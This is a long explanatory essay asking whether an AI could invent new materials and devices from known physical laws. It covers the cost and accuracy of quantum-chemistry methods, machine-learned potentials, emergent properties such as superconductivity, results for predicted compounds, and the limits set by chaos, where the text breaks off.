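Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can produce original ideas. In 2026 an OpenAI model combined techniques from two fields to disprove Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's model Fable then found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain algebraic transformations can be undone. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) takes such results as evidence that AI creativity has no fundamental limit.

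Shalyt and colleagues nevertheless found that, as of July 2026, no AI had discovered a new principle or mathematical framework in physics. In their view, new ideas are easy to produce, and the hard part is judging which ones are worth years of work, a skill that experts rarely write down. The mathematical results don't contradict this, since people had posed both questions and the rules were fixed in advance. Zahavy also limits his proposal to the physical sciences. Shalyt and colleagues allow that part of the difficulty may lie in physics itself, since human physicists haven't produced a theory comparable to general relativity in recent decades either.

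An inventor may not need to discover new physical laws. Shalyt and colleagues put transistors and antennas in a separate category, new solutions and applications, where AI has already succeeded. An AI that could never pass the Einstein test might still design a new weapon using known physical laws.

The more serious difficulty is checking the result. Anyone can confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with routine algebra, and proof assistants such as Lean can check whether each step of a longer argument follows from the axioms. An AI system can therefore generate a million attempts and discard every one that fails, without measuring anything. This is a large part of why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, but a claim that a new alloy will stay strong at 1,000 degrees cannot be checked this way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) requires independent experiment,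 observation or formal proof before anyone accepts an AI's discovery, and formal proof cannot establish how a real piece of metal behaves.

A proof could show that an alloy will hold if a certain model of its atoms is correct. But Shalyt and colleagues observe that Lean, a proof assistant, is not built to detect when its axioms need replacing. In physical design, assumptions about the material serve as axioms, and they are often approximations. Running the simulation a million times would not reveal an error in them, because every run would contain the same error.

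## If the laws are known, what does it cost to compute how matter behaves?

Erwin Schrödinger published the basic equation for electrons in atoms in 1926, and any machine with access to a library can look it up, but solving it is much harder. One useful property to calculate is a material's *band gap*, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it. In *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons*, a second post from 2023, titotal concludes that no existing method could guarantee calculating the band gap of an unfamiliar material to within 1% in any practical amount of time.

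### An equation too large to store

In its compact form, the equation is

ĤΨ = EΨ.

Ψ is the *wavefunction*, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons. Ĥ stands for the energy of the electrons' motion, their attraction to the atomic nuclei and their repulsion from one another. E is the total energy. The solution with the lowest E is the *ground state*. Comparing the ground-state energies of different arrangements of atoms shows which chemical bonds will form and how strong they are.

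The computation is difficult because electrons repel each other. If they didn't, a computer could deal with them one at a time. Instead, the wavefunction needs a separate value for every combination of their positions. On a grid with *K* points along each of the three dimensions, one electron has *K*³ possible positions, and *N* electrons have *K*³ᴺ combinations.

The repeating unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. On a grid with only ten points per dimension, its wavefunction has 10⁸⁴ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many of these are duplicates, because swapping two electrons with the same spin only changes the sign of the wavefunction. Removing the duplicates leaves about 10⁶² values, which is still nearly a trillion times the number of atoms in the Earth. The repeating unit of the most common form of titanium dioxide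 has 76 electrons and would need 10²²⁸ values before removing duplicates.

### Two ways to approximate it

Physicists avoid this problem by calculating the electron density, the average number of electrons around each point in space. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the ground-state energy depends only on this density. On the same coarse grid, the electron density of salt takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. *Density functional theory*, or DFT, is the standard method built on this result. It replaces the real electrons with imaginary ones that don't interact but have the same overall density, and puts everything this leaves out into a single correction, the *exchange-correlation functional*.

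An exact functional exists and has the same form for every molecule and material, but nobody knows what it is. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have to choose among hundreds of approximations, often with the help of experimental results. The simplest is the *local density approximation*, or LDA. It treats the electrons near each point as if they were part of a uniform gas of electrons with the same density as at that point.

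Band gaps are a particularly hard test for DFT, which is a theory of the ground state. A band gap depends on the energies needed to add or remove an electron, and researchers usually estimate it from the energies of the imaginary electrons. *The CP2K Program Package Made Simple* (2025), a guide to a simulation program, explains that these estimates would be too small even with the exact functional. So the results in titotal's example are poor partly because DFT was not designed to calculate band gaps.

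The *GW method* deals with added and removed electrons directly. *G* describes how such an electron moves through the material, and *W* describes how strongly it repels the other electrons once they have shifted away from it. A GW calculation usually starts from a DFT result and corrects it.

GW costs more, and the difference grows with the size of the system. titotal assumes that the cost of LDA grows as *N*³ and that of GW as *N*⁴, and that LDA takes one minute for 100 outer electrons on a 128-core supercomputer. If the two methods are otherwise equally fast, GW takes *N* times as long:

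| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A cube of metal oxide only about two nanometres across has ten thousand outer electrons. A computer a million times as powerful would finish the last GW calculation in a week. But computing time grows with the fourth power of the system's size, and 32⁴ is roughly a million, so in any given time the faster computer could handle a system only about 32 times larger than before.

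A better algorithm could help more. The computing time of some newer GW programs grows roughly as *N*³, which on titotal's other assumptions would cut 19,000 years to 190. The table therefore shows how much computation certain programs need, which may be far more than the minimum.

### How close the answers come

titotal took the error figures from a comparison published in 2006. LDA often underestimated band gaps by a factor of two or more. The full version of GW did much better but still missed by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

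A larger and newer comparison, *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It tested four versions of GW and two of the best DFT functionals against measured band gaps. On the 94 materials with results from every method, the better functional was off by an average of 0.58 electronvolts, the simplest GW by 0.46 and the most elaborate GW by 0.30. For comparison, the band gap of silicon is about 1.1 electronvolts. The researchers tried the most elaborate version only on materials with six atoms or fewer in the repeating unit, and it gave an answer for 101 out of 171. The whole project took several million processor-hours.

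For diamond, the most elaborate version of GW gave a gap of 5.64 electronvolts, 2.5% above the measured 5.5. The close agreement is partly luck, because two errors nearly cancel. The calculation leaves out atomic vibrations, which lower diamond's gap by about 0.4 electronvolts, and the method underestimates the gap by nearly as much for another reason. In copper chloride, where vibrations matter less, the same method gave 2.84 electronvolts against a measured 3.4. A simpler version of GW came closer, with 3.64. A designer working with a new material could not assume that the most elaborate calculation was the most accurate.

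The measurements can also be wrong. One experiment put the band gap of barium oxide at 4.8 electronvolts, while the calculation gave 4.07. Großmann and colleagues found two older experiments that gave 4.10 and 4.04, and signs that the surface of the newer sample had reacted with carbon dioxide. For beryllium selenide, they calculated a gap of 3.98. One experiment had reported 5.5, apparently because it measured a different transition, and a later one gave 3.8. Good calculations can therefore correct published data, which would help a machine that had to rely on the literature. These cases also suggest that some laboratory results would not meet titotal's 1% standard.

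### Two femtoseconds at a time

Solving for the electrons gives the forces on the atoms at one moment. To see what the material does next, a *molecular dynamics* program moves each atom a tiny distance, recalculates the forces and repeats. The steps have to be much shorter than the fastest vibrations, so they usually last about 2 femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Simulating one second takes 5 × 10¹⁴ steps. That would take 27 years at 100 microseconds of simulated time per day, a speed that requires a purpose-built supercomputer.

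Simulations that fast use simple formulas for the forces, often treating chemical bonds as springs. If every step required the one-minute LDA calculation in titotal's example, simulating roughly ten atoms for one second would take about 950 million years. Adding processors lets a program handle more atoms, but does much less to extend the simulated time, because each step starts from the positions the previous one produced.

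For many questions, however, nobody needs to simulate every step. Most of the steps leading up to a chemical reaction show atoms vibrating in place. A chemist can instead calculate the height of the energy barrier that the atoms must cross and estimate the rate from a standard formula:

rate ≈ (*kT*/*h*) × e^(−barrier/*RT*),

where *T* is the temperature and *k*, *h* and *R* are known constants. For a barrier of 20 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol, the usual unit in chemistry) at room temperature, the formula gives about one reaction per molecule per minute. Simulating that minute step by step, at 100 microseconds per day, would take over 1,600 years, whereas finding the barrier may take only a few dozen energy calculations.

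This shortcut saves time but requires an accurate energy barrier. The reaction rate depends exponentially on the barrier, so an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted rate at room temperature by a factor of about five. Chemists call an error below about 1 kcal/mol *chemical accuracy*. The shortcut also works only if the chemist has identified the right reaction. The calculation would leave out a slow process that nobody thought to look for, such as a part gradually corroding.

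### Do designers need exact answers?

The figure of 10⁸⁴ is for storing an exact wavefunction on a grid, which no practical method does. For small molecules made of light elements, chemists can already calculate energies to within about 1 kcal/mol of experiment by adding a series of corrections to a simple approximate wavefunction. The computing time for the standard method of this type, *coupled cluster*, grows as *N*⁷, so doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the time by 128. This growth is steep but far slower than exponential, and the results are accurate enough for most chemistry.

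Errors often cancel as well. A designer usually wants the difference between two energies, and a method that makes the same mistake in both will get the difference right. In the tests that Luise and colleagues report, the popular functional B3LYP was off by an average of 3.2 kcal/mol for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, but by only 0.06 for the energy differences between shapes of the same hydrocarbon chain. Those differences are much smaller to begin with, but most of the error also cancels because a chain has almost the same bonds whichever way it bends.

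It is harder to rely on errors cancelling in a new material. The simplest GW method gives more accurate band gaps when it starts from LDA than from a more sophisticated functional, because two opposite errors in how electrons screen each other roughly cancel. Großmann and colleagues found that a somewhat better version of GW agreed almost exactly with the most elaborate one for magnesium oxide but not for scandium nitride. A superintelligence might be better at recognising when errors will cancel. It could also check results by running the more computationally demanding method on small samples, but this would not reveal errors that both methods share.

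Designers can also avoid what is hard to compute. titotal's test requires an accurate answer for any material, but an inventor needs only one suitable material and can choose silicon, whose band gap is listed in handbooks. Someone designing molecular machines can make the parts large and stiff and run them slowly, so that simple mechanical models describe their motion well. Drexler took this approach with his diamond rods. It helps less with building the parts, because every assembly step makes or breaks chemical bonds, where small errors in energy matter most.

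Researchers often use inaccurate calculations to narrow a search. They might discard 90% of several thousand candidate materials with a calculation that takes little computing, and most of the rest with one that takes more. They then test the remaining candidates in a laboratory, where, according to Luise and colleagues, a large fraction fail. This saves a great many experiments, which supports the weak version of the claim about superintelligence. It gives less support to the strong version, since experiments are still needed to find out which candidates work.

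### What machine learning has added

titotal thought that machine learning mostly made calculations faster without making them more accurate. For the most common use of it in this field, that is still largely true.

A *machine-learned interatomic potential* is a model trained on the results of quantum calculations, usually DFT. Given the positions of the atoms, it predicts their energy and the forces on them without solving for the electrons. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) point out in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* that the underlying law is known here, unlike in most machine learning, where it is unknown or doesn't exist. The model is a substitute for solving that law and takes less computation. The computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms, so a system 100 times larger takes 100 times as much, compared with a million times as much for ordinary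 DFT.

Training such models takes many DFT calculations. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta collection of more than 140 million, which took billions of processor-hours. It covers 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms, including metal compounds, battery electrolytes and protein fragments. Meta used part of the collection to train the general-purpose models in *UMA* (2025). A model that reproduced these calculations perfectly would still have the errors of the functional used in them, which average 3.23 kcal/mol on GMTKN55, a standard set of chemical tests.

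*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) reports that large general-purpose models can run out of memory above about 50,000 atoms, even on an advanced graphics processor. Some smaller, specialised models, trained to imitate the large ones, can handle a million atoms. A million atoms form a cube about 20 nanometres across, and the simulation still has to advance in femtosecond steps.

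The models have sometimes worked surprisingly far from their training data. One model, trained on crystals whose atoms were near their resting positions, could run stable simulations of liquids. But Creed and colleagues judge that most successes so far are sophisticated interpolation. A model can also score well on average and still fail seriously. In one test, a model's energies were off by only 0.008 electronvolts, but its energy barriers for atoms moving through a material were off by 0.74 electronvolts. At room temperature, an error that large changes the predicted rate by a factor of about three trillion.

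This happened partly because the training data contained few atoms far from their resting positions. A later dataset included many such arrangements and corrected a related fault, in which models underestimated the forces on displaced atoms. The fix required more calculations but no new laboratory measurements. A superintelligence with enough computing power could fill many such gaps, as long as it noticed them and the underlying DFT was accurate enough.

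Microsoft's Skala is a stronger challenge to titotal's view. Skala replaces the exchange-correlation functional inside DFT with a neural network, so it improves the calculation itself instead of imitating it. Luise and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them from highly accurate wavefunction methods. On the GMTKN55 benchmark, its average error was 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for the best established functional in the comparison. That functional, which was also used for OMol25, belongs to a class that takes three to six times as long to evaluate. Skala was also off by 0.92 kcal/mol on the energies needed to break 183 small molecules into atoms, which meets the standard for chemical accuracy.

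titotal had allowed for this exception, writing that attempts to learn a better functional might improve accuracy. The result also shows how accuracy can come from computation alone. Researchers can run a very expensive method on small molecules, use the results to train a functional for larger ones, and then use the functional to train potentials for larger systems still. Measurements were not the main training data, although chemists know how far to trust the expensive method because they have compared it with experiments.

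Skala's accuracy is uneven. It performed best on 32 of the 55 groups of tests, but its energies for different arrangements of the 60 carbon atoms in C₆₀ were off by 8.2 kcal/mol, compared with 2.4 for the much older B3LYP. Its average error on 76 standard reaction barriers was 1.75 kcal/mol, enough to make a predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 19 at room temperature.

Skala's training data also contain very little about transition metals such as iron and copper, and no large set of results for *strongly correlated* systems, in which no simple approximate wavefunction is a good starting point. These systems include many magnets and some superconductors. The methods that produced most of the training data are unreliable for them, so nobody can yet supply reference results in large numbers.

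titotal's view therefore needs a limited correction. Learned potentials add speed and inherit the errors of DFT, as the post said, but learned functionals now improve accuracy for molecules made of lighter, non-metallic elements and their relatives. The band-gap example is unaffected, because Luise and colleagues tested Skala on molecules, and even the exact functional would not give correct gaps by the usual route.

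### Quantum computers

A quantum computer could hold the wavefunction directly. Its basic units, *qubits*, can be in combinations of states, and 280 perfect ones could represent the 10⁸⁴ values for the salt example. Nobody could read out all those values, because each measurement returns only one result. But an algorithm called phase estimation can extract the energy if the machine starts from a reasonable guess at the ground state.

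titotal took this route more seriously than machine learning but expected it to take many years. Real qubits make frequent errors, and correcting them takes many physical qubits for each reliable one. In 2021 Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated that calculating the energy of the iron-molybdenum cluster that bacteria use to capture nitrogen would take about four million physical qubits and four days. Later estimates are lower. IBM's Condor chip, from 2023, had 1,121 qubits, with error rates far too high for a calculation of that length.

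In a 2025 study, researchers from IBM and the Japanese institute RIKEN used up to 77 qubits and a conventional supercomputer to study iron-sulphur clusters. The best conventional calculation still gave a better estimate of the energy for the largest cluster. Quantum computers may eventually be most useful for the strongly correlated systems where Skala lacks training data, but an inventor would first need a much larger machine.

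### What hardness proofs cover

Some writers argue that no intelligence could avoid this much computation, because computer scientists have proved that the underlying problems are hard. The proofs are about classes of problems. *NP* contains the problems whose solutions an ordinary computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows as some fixed power of the problem's size. *QMA* is the counterpart for quantum computers, in which the proposed solution is a quantum state. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that a fast way of computing the exact density functional would also quickly solve every problem in QMA. Almost no one expects such a method to exist, even for quantum computers.

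This rules out a fast, exact functional that works in every case, unless most experts are wrong about QMA. But the proof covers every arrangement of forces that the mathematics allows, including ones chosen to encode difficult puzzles, so it doesn't show whether a particular material such as diamond or steel is hard to calculate. Predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in standard simplified models, yet AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well.

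Matter doesn't reliably reach its lowest-energy state, or ground state, in the hardest cases either. When a liquid cools into a glass, for example, its atoms get stuck in a disordered arrangement with higher energy. If a material settles into its ground state quickly, that state may be easier to compute, though possibly only on a quantum computer. The ground state would be the wrong thing to calculate for a glass anyway, because the glass's properties depend on how it cooled.

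Limits that rest on unproved assumptions can also turn out to be wrong. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, from 1999, was that the time needed to solve the worst cases of a problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT asks whether a list of logical conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026, with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after a Claude model found the main algorithm without human input.

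Even with the new algorithms, the time needed to solve 3-SAT can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of variables, although the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than that number in the long run. Whether every problem in NP has a fast solution (P versus NP) remains open, and the refutation gives no faster way to solve Schrödinger's equation. Still, many computer scientists had trusted the hypothesis enough to build other hardness results on it. The *N*³ and *N*⁴ in titotal's table have weaker support, since they describe the programs people have written so far, and a machine that is better at mathematics might write faster ones.

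## Why do materials show properties that theory did not predict?

Someone with a faster program for solving Schrödinger's equation would still have to decide what to look for. In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero) and found that its electrical resistance had vanished. Nobody had predicted this effect, called *superconductivity*. By the late 1920s physicists had Schrödinger's equation, which was needed to explain it, but nobody explained it until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer in 1957.

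Superconductivity is an *emergent property*, one that arises from many interacting particles and is hard to predict from the laws for single particles. The inventor of a device that depends on such properties could know every relevant law and still not know what a new material will do.

### The argument from emergence

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepts that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but argues that this does not mean anyone can work out from those laws how matter behaves.

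One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogen atoms. One end carries a negative charge and the other a positive one. But the two directions are equivalent under the laws of physics, so an unchanging state of the molecule must be an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inside-out version. In ammonia, the nitrogen passes back and forth between the hydrogens about 30 billion times a second. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never turns inside out. A large crystal with a positive and a negative end would take far longer than the age of the universe to swap them, so it stays in one of several equivalent arrangements. Physicists call this *broken symmetry*.

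An exact solution for the whole crystal would be the symmetrical mixture, and a theorist would have to know to look for the lopsided arrangement inside it. Anderson considers superconductivity a kind of broken symmetry that was extremely hard to imagine in advance. He also says that an intelligent being made of gas might find ordinary crystals more baffling than superfluid helium. That suggests the difficulty depends partly on what the theorist has already seen, and a machine with access to the scientific literature would know every kind of order people have found so far.

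Laughlin and Pines argue in *The Theory of Everything* (2000) that no one could work out the emergent rules of matter from the Schrödinger equation without experiments. They say that no computer could solve the equation accurately for more than about ten particles, and that the approximations used instead are "art keyed to experiment", which is least reliable for behaviour without precedent. They add that some collective effects are exact, and that no approximate calculation could establish an exact rule. For example, a superconducting ring traps magnetic flux only in whole multiples of a fixed amount, whatever the details of the metal.

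These arguments are not proof. Chemists now calculate accurate energies for molecules with many more than ten electrons, and the known proofs that no general method can predict a material's properties concern specially constructed models. Theorists have also predicted new emergent effects without experiments of their own. In 1962 Brian Josephson used the theory of superconductivity to predict that a current could flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating layer without any voltage, and experimenters confirmed it within a year. Anderson credits that prediction to the understanding of broken symmetry, so knowing one emergent rule can make the next easier to find.

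### Superconductors that theory can predict

According to the 1957 theory, an electron moving through a metal pulls the positively charged atoms slightly towards it. The atoms are heavy and slow, so they stay displaced after the electron has passed, and the extra positive charge attracts another electron. Below a *critical temperature*, this attraction binds electrons into pairs that share one state. An obstacle cannot slow one pair without disturbing the rest, so the current meets no resistance.

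When the attraction is weak, the critical temperature is roughly proportional to

*f* × e^(−1/*g*),

where *f* is the typical frequency of the atoms' vibrations and *g* is the strength of the attraction. Reducing *g* from 0.25 to 0.20 lowers the critical temperature by 63%, so a modest error in the calculated attraction can spoil a prediction.

The formula favours light atoms, which vibrate fastest, and hydrogen is the lightest. But theorists had to know which hydrogen compounds could exist and how their atoms were arranged. *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics* (2025) describes two methods that made the search practical from the 2000s. One searches for stable arrangements of atoms, and the other extends density functional theory to calculate vibrations and their effect on electrons.

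In 2014 theorists predicted that the hydrogen sulphide H₃S would superconduct at 191 to 204 K under about two million atmospheres. The following year experimenters found that it did so at 203 K. In 2017 theorists predicted that lanthanum hydride, LaH₁₀, would superconduct near room temperature, and experimenters soon observed superconductivity in it at 250 K.

*Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports superconductivity in a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen. An earlier calculation had predicted that the compound would superconduct up to 296 K at 250 gigapascals (about 2.5 million atmospheres), and the best sample did so up to 298 K (25 °C). The spacing of the metal atoms was within 1% of the prediction.

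Almost all knowledge of the property came from theory, but the team needed more than a dozen trials to work out how to make the compound. The calculation had indicated that it would be stable at pressures as low as 167 gigapascals, but the team's attempts below 200 failed, as did about ten more between 200 and 250. They succeeded at about 260.

A property can also go unpredicted because nobody applies an adequate theory to the material. Chemists had been making magnesium diboride since the 1950s, and suppliers sold it as an ordinary reagent. In 2001 Jun Akimitsu's group in Japan found that it superconducts at 39 K. According to *Inverse design of superconductors and semiconductors with differentiable foundation models* (2026), it still has the highest critical temperature of any conventional superconductor at ordinary pressure. Theorists soon explained its superconductivity with existing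 theory, although simplified calculations leave out the difference in pairing strength between its two groups of electrons. A systematic computer search could probably have identified it as a superconductor some years earlier.

### The copper oxides

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM found signs of superconductivity at about 30 K in a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, above the previous record of 23 K. Researchers have since found related compounds, called *cuprates*, that superconduct above 130 K at ordinary pressure. The discovery was a surprise because such ceramics are usually poor conductors. The simplest version of density functional theory predicts that the undoped parent compound is a metal, but it is an insulator.

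Forty years later, the mechanism "remains unresolved", according to *Chemical Perspectives on Cuprate Superconductivity* (2026). Bathinda (2026), in *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, describes three main schools of thought:

- Magnetic fluctuations bind the electrons, much as vibrating atoms do in ordinary superconductors.
- Repulsion alone is enough, if the electrons pair in a pattern that keeps them out of each other's way.
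- The pairing comes from *superexchange*, a magnetic interaction that favours opposite spins on neighbouring atoms.

A 2022 experiment found fewer electron pairs where moving charge between copper and oxygen took more energy. The size of the effect agreed reasonably well with a computer calculation, but Bathinda considers the calculation's link to superexchange subtle, and the dispute continues.

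Theory worked for the hydrides because their electrons spread through the metal and interact weakly enough for density functional theory to describe them well. Physicists also already understood how the electrons pair. In the cuprates, repulsion between electrons is too strong to treat as a small correction. Several kinds of order also compete, and Laughlin and Pines point out that subtle details can determine which one dominates. A calculation may therefore have to be very accurate just to identify the right state.

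A superintelligence might find the explanation for superconductivity in cuprates in existing measurements. Hiroi (2026), in *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists*, calls the present understanding fragmented but expects the explanation to be fairly simple. An inventor could also use a cuprate without knowing why it superconducts, because others have measured its properties. Manufacturers of superconducting tape already do this.

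### A drug that changed its crystal form

The same molecules can often pack into more than one crystal structure, called *polymorphs*, which can have quite different properties. Abbott Laboratories began selling the HIV drug ritonavir in 1996. In early 1998, many batches of capsules started failing a test of how well they dissolved. A previously unknown polymorph, form II, had appeared that was more stable and much less soluble than the original form, and Abbott had to withdraw the capsules.

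Bauer, Spanton and colleagues (2001) found in *Ritonavir* that form II of the drug ritonavir does not easily start to crystallize, even with seed crystals present, unless the solution contains far more of the drug than it would normally hold. They concluded that a breakdown product of the drug had probably started the crystals off in such a solution. Chemists have since found more forms, and the company Improved Pharma announced the structure of one in *Publication of Crystal Structure of Ritonavir Form IV* (2026), nearly thirty years after the drug's launch.

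Researchers have become much better at calculating which crystal forms a molecule can take. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre runs blind tests in which research groups receive a molecule's chemical formula and try to predict its unpublished crystal structure. In the seventh test, reported in 2024, many methods reproduced the known forms of a small, flexible molecule used in farming, but few groups succeeded with the more complex targets. Two groups correctly predicted disorder in a crystal, which no group had done in earlier blind tests.

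Polymorphs are hard to rank by stability because their energies often differ by less than half a kilocalorie per mole, which is below the usual standard of chemical accuracy. Calculations also tend to find many more plausible forms than chemists observe. A modern calculation might have shown Abbott that ritonavir had a more stable form, but predicting whether and when that form would appear would have been much harder.

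### Stable compounds that do not form

Materials databases now list hundreds of thousands of inorganic compounds as stable, meaning that no combination of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower calculated energy. These energies are usually calculated for perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, but chemists make most compounds at furnace temperatures.

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly stable. Eight formed an ordered crystal, but two of these had a different structure from the one predicted, and three were already known. By the researchers' strict standard, only three were both new and as predicted. Eleven of the other samples separated into several different compounds. In ten, elements that should have occupied separate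 positions appeared to be mixed at random, although X-rays could not confirm or rule this out for three of them, because some elements, such as iron and cobalt, scatter X-rays almost identically.

A similar problem led to the dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none were new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

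In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in their paper's title and explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. Their manual check confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that the revised count still includes partly disordered versions of the targets. Szymanski and colleagues defend the robot's ability to make materials, but the claim that it had found dozens of unknown ones no longer holds.

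### Hit rates for predicted superconductors

The *hit rate* is the share of computer-made designs that work when someone builds and measures them. It depends heavily on what counts as working. In *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors*, Prakash, Gibson and colleagues (2025) used a generative AI model to propose 200,000 crystal structures. Successive calculations reduced these to 773 with predicted critical temperatures above 5 K. The team made 18, and nine superconducted above 4.2 K, the lowest temperature they tested.

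X-rays showed that the predicted structures had generally not formed, so the apparent hit rate of one half is misleading. Most of the samples were disordered alloys or mixtures, often similar to known superconductors. One compound of niobium, tantalum and zirconium had a predicted critical temperature of 19.6 K, but the sample was a disordered alloy with a critical temperature of 9.7 K. Known niobium–zirconium alloys have critical temperatures of about 8 to 11 K.

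The predictions also depended on a number for the repulsion between electrons. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.21 lowered one prediction from 6.6 K to 1.7 K. Researchers usually choose this number by convention instead of calculating it, so predictions of this kind are not quite made from first principles.

The table compares this result with other trials of predicted compounds, including two that Di Gianluca and colleagues describe. Gautier and colleagues searched one well-understood chemical family, while Narayan and colleagues looked for sulphides and selenides in combinations of elements with no known compounds.

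| Trial | Attempted | Successes | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | New compound with the predicted structure |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | Predicted compound formed |
| Szymanski and colleagues, corrected | 57 | 36 | Target formed, even if known or partly disordered |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | Ordered crystal formed, even if known |
| Prakash and colleagues | 18 | 9 | Sample superconducted above 4.2 K |

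Some newer searches have produced the compounds they aimed for. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026) describes ElementsClaw, an AI agent that picked out 68,000 possible superconductors. As Zhao Guangli (2026) reported in China Science Daily, the agent screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of graphics-processor time, and researchers have made four of its candidates and confirmed that they superconduct. For one of them, the agent first corrected a wrong structure in an existing database. The highest critical temperature was 6.5 K, below the 9 K of pure niobium. The researchers have not tried to make the rest, so four out of 68,000 is not a success rate, but it shows how much faster a computer can propose materials than a laboratory can test them.

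### What the perfect crystal leaves out

Even a successful prediction usually describes a perfect crystal, and no real material is perfect. A perfect copper crystal should withstand a shear stress of more than a billion pascals before its layers of atoms slide over each other, but real crystals of pure copper start to deform permanently at around a million pascals. They contain *dislocations*, lines along which an extra layer of atoms ends, which can move through the crystal a little at a time, like a wrinkle in a carpet. Three scientists worked this out independently in 1934, long before anyone saw a dislocation move, but they were explaining the weakness already measured in real metals.

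A material's properties also depend on how it is made. Steel cooled quickly in water is much harder and more brittle than the same steel cooled slowly, because its atoms don't have time to rearrange. One family of cuprates is insulating with six oxygen atoms in each repeating unit and superconducts at about 90 K with nearly seven. The number depends on how the material is heated in oxygen. Song and colleagues' samples superconducted at temperatures from 271 to 298 K, perhaps because they contained slightly different amounts of hydrogen.

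Some properties are less sensitive to impurities. Laughlin and Pines note, for example, that non-magnetic impurities barely affect conventional superconductors. A designer can rely on such properties, or on a standard material whose supplier has measured its defects, but no one has yet made those measurements for a newly invented material.

### Effort, computing power or missing information?

Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained superconductivity without a computer. Einstein, Bohr and Feynman had all tried and failed, so the theory took so long because the idea was difficult. Experiments helped, especially the 1950 finding that heavier isotopes of mercury superconduct at slightly lower temperatures, which suggested that vibrating atoms were involved. But Herbert Fröhlich had proposed that mechanism before he heard of the result. A better theorist might have explained superconductivity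 many years earlier from results already published.

The low hit rate for database compounds also reflects how people chose them. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that eleven of their 34 targets met three conditions: a low predicted chance of disorder, an energy on the stable side (by any margin) in one particular database, and no vibration that would pull the crystal apart. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers found this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new compounds. But it required no new density functional calculations, and it suggests that better use of existing data could avoid many failed experiments.

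The databases contain errors that more careful computing could reduce. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another. Accounting for temperature and disorder takes much more work, and Di Gianluca and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for every possible compound. An inventor could do it for a single compound of interest.

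Abbott could not have learned from more computing that a particular solution of ritonavir contained a trace of the wrong substance. The company could have looked for undiscovered crystal forms before the launch by crystallising the drug under many different conditions, as manufacturers now routinely do, but that would have required more experiments.

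## Does chaos put a device's behaviour beyond prediction?

A trace of the wrong substance was probably enough to start the crystals that ruined ritonavir, but chemists could have detected it. In a chaotic system, a difference too small for any instrument to measure can decide the outcome.

If two copies of a chaotic system start out differing by a small amount δ₀, the difference grows exponentially, and after a time *t* it is about

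δ(*t*) = δ₀ × e^(*t*/τ).

Here τ is the *Lyapunov time*, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Someone who can tolerate an error of Δ can therefore predict the system for a time

*t* = τ × ln(Δ/δ₀).

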